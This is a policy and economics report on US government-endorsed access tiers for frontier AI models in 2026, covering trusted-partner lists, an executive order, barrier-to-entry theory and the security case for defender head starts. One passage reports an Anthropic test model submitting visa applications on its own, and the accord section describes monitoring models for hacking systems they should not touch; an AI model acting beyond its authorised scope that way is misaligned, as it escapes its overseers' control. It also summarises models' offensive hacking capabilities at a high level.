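# Government-Approved Tiers of AI Access and Their Effect on Market Entry

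## What an access tier is and which markets it can close

An access tier is a level of access to an AI model that a developer opens only to users who meet certain conditions. In 2026, American AI companies released several of their strongest models this way, to a short list of organizations first and to others later or not at all, and the US government began to influence who got onto the lists. The restrictions are mainly for security, because the newest models can find software flaws that attackers could use. But the lists also determine which companies can build on the best models, which raises the old economic question of when official permission keeps new competitors out of a market.

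SpecterOps, a firm that tests clients' computer networks by attacking them with permission, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model that OpenAI released in August 2026 to approved customers only. A hypothetical competitor with equal skill but no approval would have to use OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% of advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that turns a flaw into a break-in), while GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%.

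Most of that gap reflects permission rather than skill, because the test measures how often a model refuses. Results were mixed on benchmarks of exploit writing. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher on one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its outer safeguards off, scored higher on the standard version of another. The unlisted firm lacks permission to use abilities that the general model largely has.

Both models are dual-use, meaning that the same abilities serve legitimate work and serious harm. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) makes the strong claim that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take exactly the same reasoning. CrowdStrike, a security company on several of the lists, wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that frontier models "raise the ceiling for both offense and defense". This is why people speak of a defender head start, a period in which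 the people who protect systems can use a capability before attackers can.

A tier's conditions may be stated or unstated. OpenAI states many of its own. Of its two tiers for security work, Daybreak Blue removes the general model's outer filters and Daybreak Red adds the specialized models. OpenAI tells applicants on its help page that it weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A firm with thousands of customers can probably show that ability more easily than a firm with ten. A model can also require more than one approval. According to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), the successor model that OpenAI launched in November requires Daybreak Red access and then a further approval.

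The White House has been less open. It finished a framework for testing new models in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Meanwhile, amid confusion, companies were competing to become "trusted partners", which may use a new model before its general release (The Information, *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*).

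A tier is state-endorsed when a government sets, approves or strongly influences its members or its conditions. OpenAI describes the Daybreak checks as its own, so Daybreak is a private tier. The first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, was clearly state-endorsed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the model. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work, is harder to classify. Anthropic launched it in April with partners such as Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more, after weeks of work with Anthropic's partners, open-source maintainers and the US government.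 It is unclear how much say officials had over which organizations were added.

Tiers work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it without permission. Open-weight developers therefore have no early-use list to offer, and their models are the obvious fallback for a firm left off another developer's list.

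### Three gates and three markets

An incumbent is a firm already established in a particular market, and an entrant is a firm trying to get into it. CrowdStrike, for example, is an incumbent in security software but only a customer in the market for AI models. People arguing about AI tiers often confuse three separate permissions, each of which affects a different market.

A release gate controls who may put a model on the market, so it can close the model market, where developers compete to build and sell models. The United States has a voluntary version. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted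 partners receive it. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Voluntary arrangements can still restrict developers in practice. Anthropic took two models offline in June to comply with a presidential directive.

It is not obvious which developers the review burdens most, because a small developer might be exempt from rules it has never seen. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the unpublished rules were large, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) found in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that officials meant to exempt cheaper open models from the review.

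An early-use gate controls who may use a model before its general release, or a version that is never generally released. It can close the application market, meaning the market for products built on models. Executive Order 14409 also covers this gate, in a clause that lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, reads the clause as giving the federal government a role in deciding who gets early access. The order limits the government's own access to 30 days. It doesn't limit how long trusted partners may then have exclusive access, which matters more for competition.

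The imaginary security firm is held up at this step. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names sixteen partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and SpecterOps, that may build the restricted models into their products and services. Their customers do not get the models themselves. A hospital that wants this kind of help has to buy it from an approved partner or win approval of its own. Other firms may apply to join, but access is already a selling point for those approved. In CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models*, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer presents the company's place in the Anthropic and OpenAI programs as a reason to resell its products. Economists use the term foreclosure when a firm's rivals cannot get an input or a customer they need to compete.

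A sales gate controls who may sell to public bodies, so it can close the government market to model makers as well as to the firms that build on their models. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can keep a company's products out of defense work. The label was on hold by April, according to *Project Glasswing* by the security managers' association ASIS.

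A single gate can affect more than one market. A release gate that slowed open-weight models would also hurt application firms, which would lose their fallback. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate, so a firm that already works with such a model may have an edge in selling to those buyers.

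### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

Economists have argued since the 1950s about what counts as a barrier to entry, and an approval rule can be a barrier under one of the two standard definitions but not the other. McAfee and Mialon (2004) compare the definitions in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*. Joe Bain (1956) defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler (1968) defined it more narrowly, as a cost that entrants must bear and incumbents did not.

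An approval fee illustrates the difference. Suppose a security product has 30,000 possible customers, and the number willing to buy falls evenly from all of them at a price of zero to none at $1,200. Serving one more customer costs nothing, and each approved firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses the same textbook set-up, but the dollar figures here are invented.

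| Approved firms | Price | Customers served | Profit per firm, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | 15,000 | $9 million |
| 2 | $400 | 20,000 | $4 million |
| 3 | $300 | 22,500 | $2.25 million |

Suppose approval costs $5 million, which a firm pays once and cannot recover. One firm has already paid the fee and been approved. A second firm would spend $5 million to earn $4 million, so it stays out, and the first keeps charging $600 and earning $4 million above its costs. The fee is a barrier to entry under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's, because the incumbent paid it too.

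If the incumbent instead joined the list free, as a founding partner, there is a $5 million barrier by Stigler's test. The second firm would still lose $1 million by entering, so it still stays out. If the fee is then cut to $3 million for newcomers only, a second firm enters and the price drops to $400, though there is still a barrier by Stigler's test. A third firm would earn only $2.25 million before the fee and would stay out, so a lower barrier remains by Bain's definition. Schmalensee concludes from the algebra that the amount of entry depends on what the entrant must pay, not on what the incumbent once paid.

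Stigler's wording is also ambiguous about timing. CentroCompetencia, a Chilean research center on competition law, notes a dispute over whether he meant costs that incumbents do not pay now or costs that they never paid. If the incumbent in the first case bought its approval ten years ago and owes nothing today, the cost of approval is a barrier to entry only if he meant costs that incumbents do not pay now.

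Bain's definition is therefore more useful for judging whether a list keeps rivals out. Stigler's addresses another concern, whether the list treats newcomers worse than the firms already on it. The White House's AI accord with large developers illustrates the difference. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So far only established firms bear that cost. If officials later asked the same of everyone, a small laboratory would face a similar bill with far less revenue to pay it. That could be a barrier in Bain's sense but would not be one in Stigler's.

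American courts have used both definitions. McAfee and Mialon cite a 1984 case against AT&T in which the court treated the need for heavy capital spending as a barrier, and a 1986 insurance case in which another court applied Stigler's test and found no barrier. The federal appeals court for the western states accepts either definition, according to a US submission to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries (FTC 2005). The submission also quotes a ruling that gives "certain regulatory requirements" as an example of a barrier.

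Both definitions concern the long run, so they are hard to apply to AI, where a tier may last only weeks. McAfee and Mialon propose a separate category for costs that only delay entry but do harm through the delay. They also distinguish barriers that work alone from "ancillary" ones that matter only in combination with others. A month's head start could be ancillary, with serious effects where customers sign long contracts but trivial ones where they switch suppliers easily. When these papers appeared, Schmalensee found essentially no systematic empirical work on what slows entry.

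### Signs of entrenchment

If state-endorsed tiers entrench incumbents, there should be fewer entrants, market shares that barely change for years, higher prices and slower innovation. Each has to be compared with what would have happened without the tier, because a price can fall and still be higher than it would otherwise have been. That comparison is hard to make when the product changes every few months. Stable shares alone are weak evidence of entrenchment, since a firm with a large share cannot charge monopoly prices if others could easily and quickly start making the same thing. Stable shares combined with high profits and no new entrants are much stronger evidence.

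A fall in the number of firms, which critics of approval schemes tend to cite first, is weaker evidence of harm to competition than it seems, because competition itself drives some firms out. The OECD's *Barriers to exit* warns that weak firms that stay in a market tie up money and skilled people that better firms could use. A lack of new entrants is not conclusive either. *Deconstructing entry barriers* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, says that where profits are low, an absence of entry is consistent with active competition among existing firms. It also advises caution about asking potential rivals whether they plan to enter, because they may know that their answers will influence the regulator. The same caution applies to AI start-ups that say an approved list has shut them out, and to firms on the list that say it has not.

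More firms can leave society poorer overall. In the example above, with the $3 million fee, the second firm's entry makes customers $3.5 million better off and earns the newcomer $1 million, but it costs the incumbent $5 million. The total falls by $500,000 if the fee pays for real work such as audits. US antitrust policy focuses on customers' gains and would still favor the entry, but someone who also counts the cost of the approval process might not.

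Four older American permission systems have run long enough that these signs should be visible in their records. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, tests whether a cloud computing service meets a standard set of security controls before federal agencies use it. A facility clearance tests whether the government can trust a company with classified information, given its owners, senior managers and any foreign control. A spectrum license lets a firm transmit on a band of radio frequencies, and for commercial mobile networks the main test is who bids the most at auction. Registration under ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, tests very little. Makers and exporters of military goods tell the State Department who owns and runs them and pay a fee, then face close scrutiny later, when they apply to export something.

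## How the US government came to influence who gets new AI models, 2025 to 2026

The US government first sorted companies into levels of AI access in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and those levels applied to chips rather than models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country but made exceptions for the buyers that officials trusted most. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the levels.

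| Buyer | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Based in the US or one of 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted within those countries |
| Data center company from those countries with "universal" approved status | Could build in most of the world, with at most 25% of its computing power outside the US and the 18 allies and less than 7% in any single country there |
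| Company from most other countries with "national" approved status | Up to 320,000 chips through 2027 |
| Company in most other countries without approved status | About 1,700 chips a year, and more only with a license |
| Based in China or a country under a US arms embargo | Tight restrictions, as before |

Universal status favored large companies because its limits were percentages of a company's chips. A cloud company with a million chips could have put 250,000 of them outside the allied countries, including almost 70,000 in a single country such as India. A newer American rival with 100,000 chips could have put fewer than 7,000 in India, which might be too few to win a large contract there. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from the semiconductor research newsletter SemiAnalysis, similarly argued that the rule eased overseas deployment for a few trusted American cloud companies, namely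 Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

The rule also covered the trained parameters of closed models that had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Exporting them would have needed a license, which officials would normally have refused for destinations outside the allied countries. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one. The US government made a similar exemption for open models in 2026.

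The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement but gave no date or indication of its content, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted. Later, while preparing new chip rules, the Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the old one, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* judged that some of the ideas then under discussion would be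 even more burdensome.

Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's license requirements, so it is unknown whether its tiers would have protected the large cloud firms. But a company could read the rule, find its own category and apply for approved status. Companies trying to become trusted partners in 2026 have had much less guidance on how to qualify.

### The companies' own lists

AI developers were restricting access to their strongest security models before the government had a formal role in choosing who could use them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing two months before Executive Order 14409, and OpenAI has run Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

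Even if officials had stayed out entirely, some firms would have had Claude Mythos Preview while their competitors did not, because Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release widely. The government is therefore responsible for the effect of its endorsement, which is the difference between the list of firms that Anthropic or OpenAI would have drawn up alone and the list that emerged after officials became involved. Nobody can observe the first list once officials are involved. Glasswing's first round of partners is probably the closest thing to it, and those that Anthropic named were already big companies.

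### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The administration nearly issued its order in May. It had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, but canceled after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, its former AI czar, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to the US lead over China.

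Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main change was to shorten the government's preview of new models from a maximum of 90 days to 30. A 90-day preview could have taken up almost the whole time between OpenAI's launches of GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and its successor in November.

The third section of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), deals with new models. Clause (a) gave several agencies 60 days to develop the classified hacking tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency applies the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

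Secrecy serves a security purpose, since a published test would show attackers what officials consider dangerous. It also makes planning harder for developers, who cannot run the tests themselves, though officials may share results "as appropriate". A large laboratory that talks to the agencies every week can probably estimate the threshold roughly, but a start-up probably can't.

The voluntary framework in clause (b) includes the 30-day government preview and the joint choice of trusted partners. It also lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model, and it requires protections for the developer's confidentiality and intellectual property during the preview.

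The order is vaguest about the joint choice of partners. It gives that choice two purposes, to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. It names no official to make the choice, lists no criteria, and provides for no applications or appeals. "Collaborate" could mean that a developer sends officials a list and listens to their comments, or that officials strike out the names they dislike. The wording permits both, and under the second reading officials could exclude a firm that had annoyed the administration.

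Clause (c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, is the basis for describing the system as voluntary. Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, and the clause rules out using the order to build one. But it applies only to the order's third section. Section 5 leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, so an agency that wanted to restrict a model could still look for authority in those laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a firm left off a list would need another legal basis to sue.

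Two less-noticed parts of section 2 could also affect competition. One created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Participation is voluntary, but the order does not specify who may participate. The other told the White House budget office to look for federal grant money for applicants developing AI tools that find software flaws. That money could help new firms, which few of the other measures described here could do.

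Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain control over much more than model security. Events that month partly supported Thierer's view.

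### June and July 2026

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued a directive against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Clause (c) restricts only the order's own section on new models, so the directive did not break the order's terms. It showed developers that the government could get a model withdrawn even while its formal model reviews remained voluntary. Developers would have to consider this when deciding whether to volunteer for a review.

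On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, and Mythos 5 became available again to some customers. The administration had approved the customers for both models, according to O'Brien's report. In July the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's Fable line also returned to general sale, and by December the company was selling a newer version.

The evidence for these events varies in quality. Any customer could see that Anthropic's models had gone offline. The claim that officials approved individual customers comes from news reports, and the scope of the officials' role is disputed. On July 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC reported that the White House would approve the partners, which the White House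 denied. The denial is hard to evaluate without knowing exactly what it covered, because officials might have vetted the customers for one release in June without planning to do so for every release.

Technology companies found the change hard to follow. Many had backed Trump expecting the government to leave AI alone. By the end of June, some were nostalgic for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Although the industry had objected to the Diffusion Rule, this preference makes sense if companies most dislike being unable to predict the next decision.

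### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, an official told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The order requires classified tests but does not require the framework itself to be either secret or published.

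Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended White House briefings on August 4 and spoke anonymously. Their fullest account is in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor a national security risk was clearly defined.

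The public order refers to AI models in general, whereas the framework covers only closed ones and reportedly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported the same exemption, so it is better supported than most of the other details. The exemption matters for competition because developers of open-weight models can apparently avoid the whole process.

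According to Axios's sources, the framework would limit employees' access to a closed model during the 30-day review and require it to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form rather than early versions.

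A small developer would have to build most of this security, which a large one probably already has, and might have to deal with several agencies at once. But according to the same sources, many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the framework. It would then mainly burden firms already near the frontier and any newcomer that catches up with them. The newcomer would face the security costs just as it became a serious competitor.

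The sources could not say which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Companies not invited to the briefings did not know what the framework contained. Stan reported that in September, with the text still unpublished, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to release it.

By then The Information was describing membership of the trusted partner program as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". In October the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order. It argued more broadly that people should not have to accept important AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when they could ask for evidence they can verify.

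Because the list of partners is secret, an excluded firm cannot tell whether it failed a test, filled in the wrong form or lacked the right contacts, so it does not know what to change. Officials may be choosing partners by sensible criteria, such as how many hospitals or power stations a firm protects, but even honest officials would find it difficult to prove that their choices were fair.

### The September accord

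On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that day, he had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Later White House statements refer to Musk's company as SpaceX.

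Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behavior, including whether it hacks into systems it was not supposed to touch. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

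The accord creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding. Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that it set no penalties and no timeline.

According to reports in Semafor and Politico that Stan summarizes, the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch at the White House. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, three for Semafor and five for Politico, but they agree on Zuckerberg's leading role.

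Zuckerberg and Musk helped stop the May draft, and four months later both signed the accord. One explanation is that they objected to government review but not to safety checks that companies run themselves. Another is that large companies prefer standards they have written, which may also suit their size. Both explanations could be true, and the accord's text does not show which mattered more.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, which makes it difficult to treat the accord as something every incumbent needs to join. Its four layers also do not address who may use a model early. At least on the published terms, signing was neither required nor enough to become a trusted partner.

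### The task force and the December deadlines

In early October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission enforces American competition law, so its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would have a role in any case about companies shutting out rivals while also helping to run the body that negotiates with the largest AI developers.

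After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behavior by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, they did not create a new rule, and Emil Michael, the defense official responsible for the reporting system, had not yet built it.

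At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on February 12, 2027. Members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. The June order's test for covered models did not include biosecurity, so the report could lead to restrictions on a wider range of models. The White House's account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

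Oversight also moved closer to the president. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), as of November, staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the center's independence. The June order gives the decision on covered models to the National Security Agency, so this does not mean the White House took over the tests. But the informal reporting does make it harder for a company to get a technical opinion from officials at some distance from politics.

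On December 3 the task force met the six signatories and agreed the accord's first deadlines. Semafor reported them, citing an anonymous official, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Besides hiring an external auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House said the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post).

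These commitments are still voluntary. They include a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a company could hire one on December 31 and meet the deadline even if the audit took years.

The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded this industry group in 2023. A single channel is convenient for officials and could help the companies agree on common standards. But a smaller developer outside the group may learn about those standards only after its larger competitors have helped to write them.

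Meanwhile, companies continued to run their own access tiers, including OpenAI's for GPT-6-Cyber in November. It is unclear how much officials influenced that tier's conditions. The December commitments cover audits and internal controls but do not explain how a company becomes a trusted partner.

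## The security case for restricting who can use powerful models

The security case for access tiers starts with externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to frontier models that make hacking easier. The costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and developers don't fully count them when deciding what to release and to whom.

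A free market might sell a model too widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's access costs $1,000 and is worth $2,000 to an honest customer, and that serving the customer costs nothing. One buyer in 10,000 is a criminal who uses the model to do $50 million of damage. Each sale causes an expected $5,000 of damage to strangers, so society loses about $3,000 per sale, although the seller and the typical buyer each gain $1,000. If identity checks cut the criminals to one buyer in 100,000, the expected damage falls to $500, and selling to those who pass benefits society as long as the checks cost less than $1,500 per customer.

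In a free market, developers might also release models too early. A developer that waits a month loses a month's sales, while most of the benefit of waiting goes to people who will never be its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risks may fall behind faster rivals.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that chooses how much AI to use in its own business to maximize its profit, π. A planner who also counted losses to outsiders would instead maximize W = π − e·p·L, where p is the chance of a break-in, L is the loss it causes, and e measures how much of that loss spills over to outsiders. When e is above zero, the planner never uses more AI than the company would, and often uses less.

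Courts could in principle give developers a reason to prevent misuse by making them pay for the damage, without any list of approved users. But the *Safety Report* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A bank that discovers a break-in may never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

Small firms may suffer most from cyberattacks made with powerful models. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, suggests that cybersecurity could become another barrier to entry for small and foreign companies. Releasing a dangerous model to everyone could therefore hurt entrants too, and this harm has to be weighed against the competitive harm of limiting access to a list of approved users.

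### Why defenders would go first

An externality justifies some restriction, but giving the model to a few organizations early makes sense only if it reduces total harm. Supporters argue that early access does so because defending software takes longer than attacking it.

A developer cannot sell a model's defensive abilities without its offensive ones. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. General improvements in coding and reasoning made it better at both repairing and breaking software.

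An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a company has to deal with all the serious ones. The defender must find each flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit that works (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, *The Oracle's Gambit*, 2026). Patching is especially disruptive for hospitals and utilities, which run around the clock (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*). Shipping a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new software to locate the flaw. That used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

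The software industry already gives defenders time to fix flaws by delaying publication. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and typically waits 90 days, sometimes 30 more, before publishing it. The delay protects users only if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime, and cheap AI makes it more likely that they will. Landolt and colleagues therefore propose delaying access to the model that finds the flaws.

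The argument uses a game with three players. A developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get its new model. The defender then races to patch each flaw before the attacker can exploit it. Each side attempts one step per round, and a better model raises the chance that a step succeeds. Once the attacker has an exploit, the exploit does damage every round in proportion to the share of computers still unpatched.

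A simplified example shows how much a head start could reduce damage. Suppose every step succeeds with the model and none succeeds without it, and an attack does 100 units of damage per round when no computer has the patch. With no head start, the attacker strikes in the third round and the defender releases the patch in the fourth. The table gives the total damage if a quarter of users install the patch in each later round, and if a tenth do.

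| Defender's head start | Damage if a quarter install per round | Damage if a tenth install per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 650 |
| 2 rounds | 150 | 450 |
| 4 rounds | 75 | 360 |
| 6 rounds | 0 | 210 |

If attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, defenders suffer heavy losses even if the model is perfect, because attackers have fewer steps to take. When defenders get access first, they lose much of that head start because they are slow to install fixes.

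For the full calculation, Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate how likely each step was to succeed. Across the range of estimates, giving the defender the model first was best for both the defender and the developer. Releasing the model to both sides at once did not help the defender and could leave the defender worse off. Withholding it from both created no advantage.

These success rates are estimated rather than measured. The developer in the game also cares about the defender's losses, which a commercial developer has too little reason to do. The game has only one defender, who always gets the model first, whereas thousands of real organizations write and run software. A company left off the list gets no head start of its own, although it benefits if its suppliers are on the list. Any head start is also temporary, since the UK government's AI Security Institute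 (AISI) found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking tests.

### What the models can do

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it published test results that explained its caution about the model. In one test, its researchers gave the model a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed in a later version. Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

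Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash the models caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

A thousand model runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found dozens of flaws, including one that was 27 years old. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked a model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

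Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, which may be the most important figure for the security case. If the company had released the model to everyone that day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. Early access meanwhile helped defenders such as Mozilla, which used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Landolt and colleagues.

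Outsiders could not check all of Anthropic's claims about the model. Professional reviewers examined 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* criticized Anthropic for not publishing how often the model's unfiltered output raised false alarms. A model that produces thousands of false alarms is much less useful to an unskilled attacker, who cannot tell which reports are real.

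AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

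The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and local governments probably have systems closer to the weakly defended kind.

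AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete a second, harder one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do on their own was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend.

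Mythos Preview also found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that human experts had reviewed for two years. Digital signatures prove that a message is authentic, and HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was designed to withstand future quantum computers. The model worked with one Anthropic researcher, who was not a specialist in that kind of cryptography, and found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. For the smallest version, it cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a reduction of roughly 67 million times.

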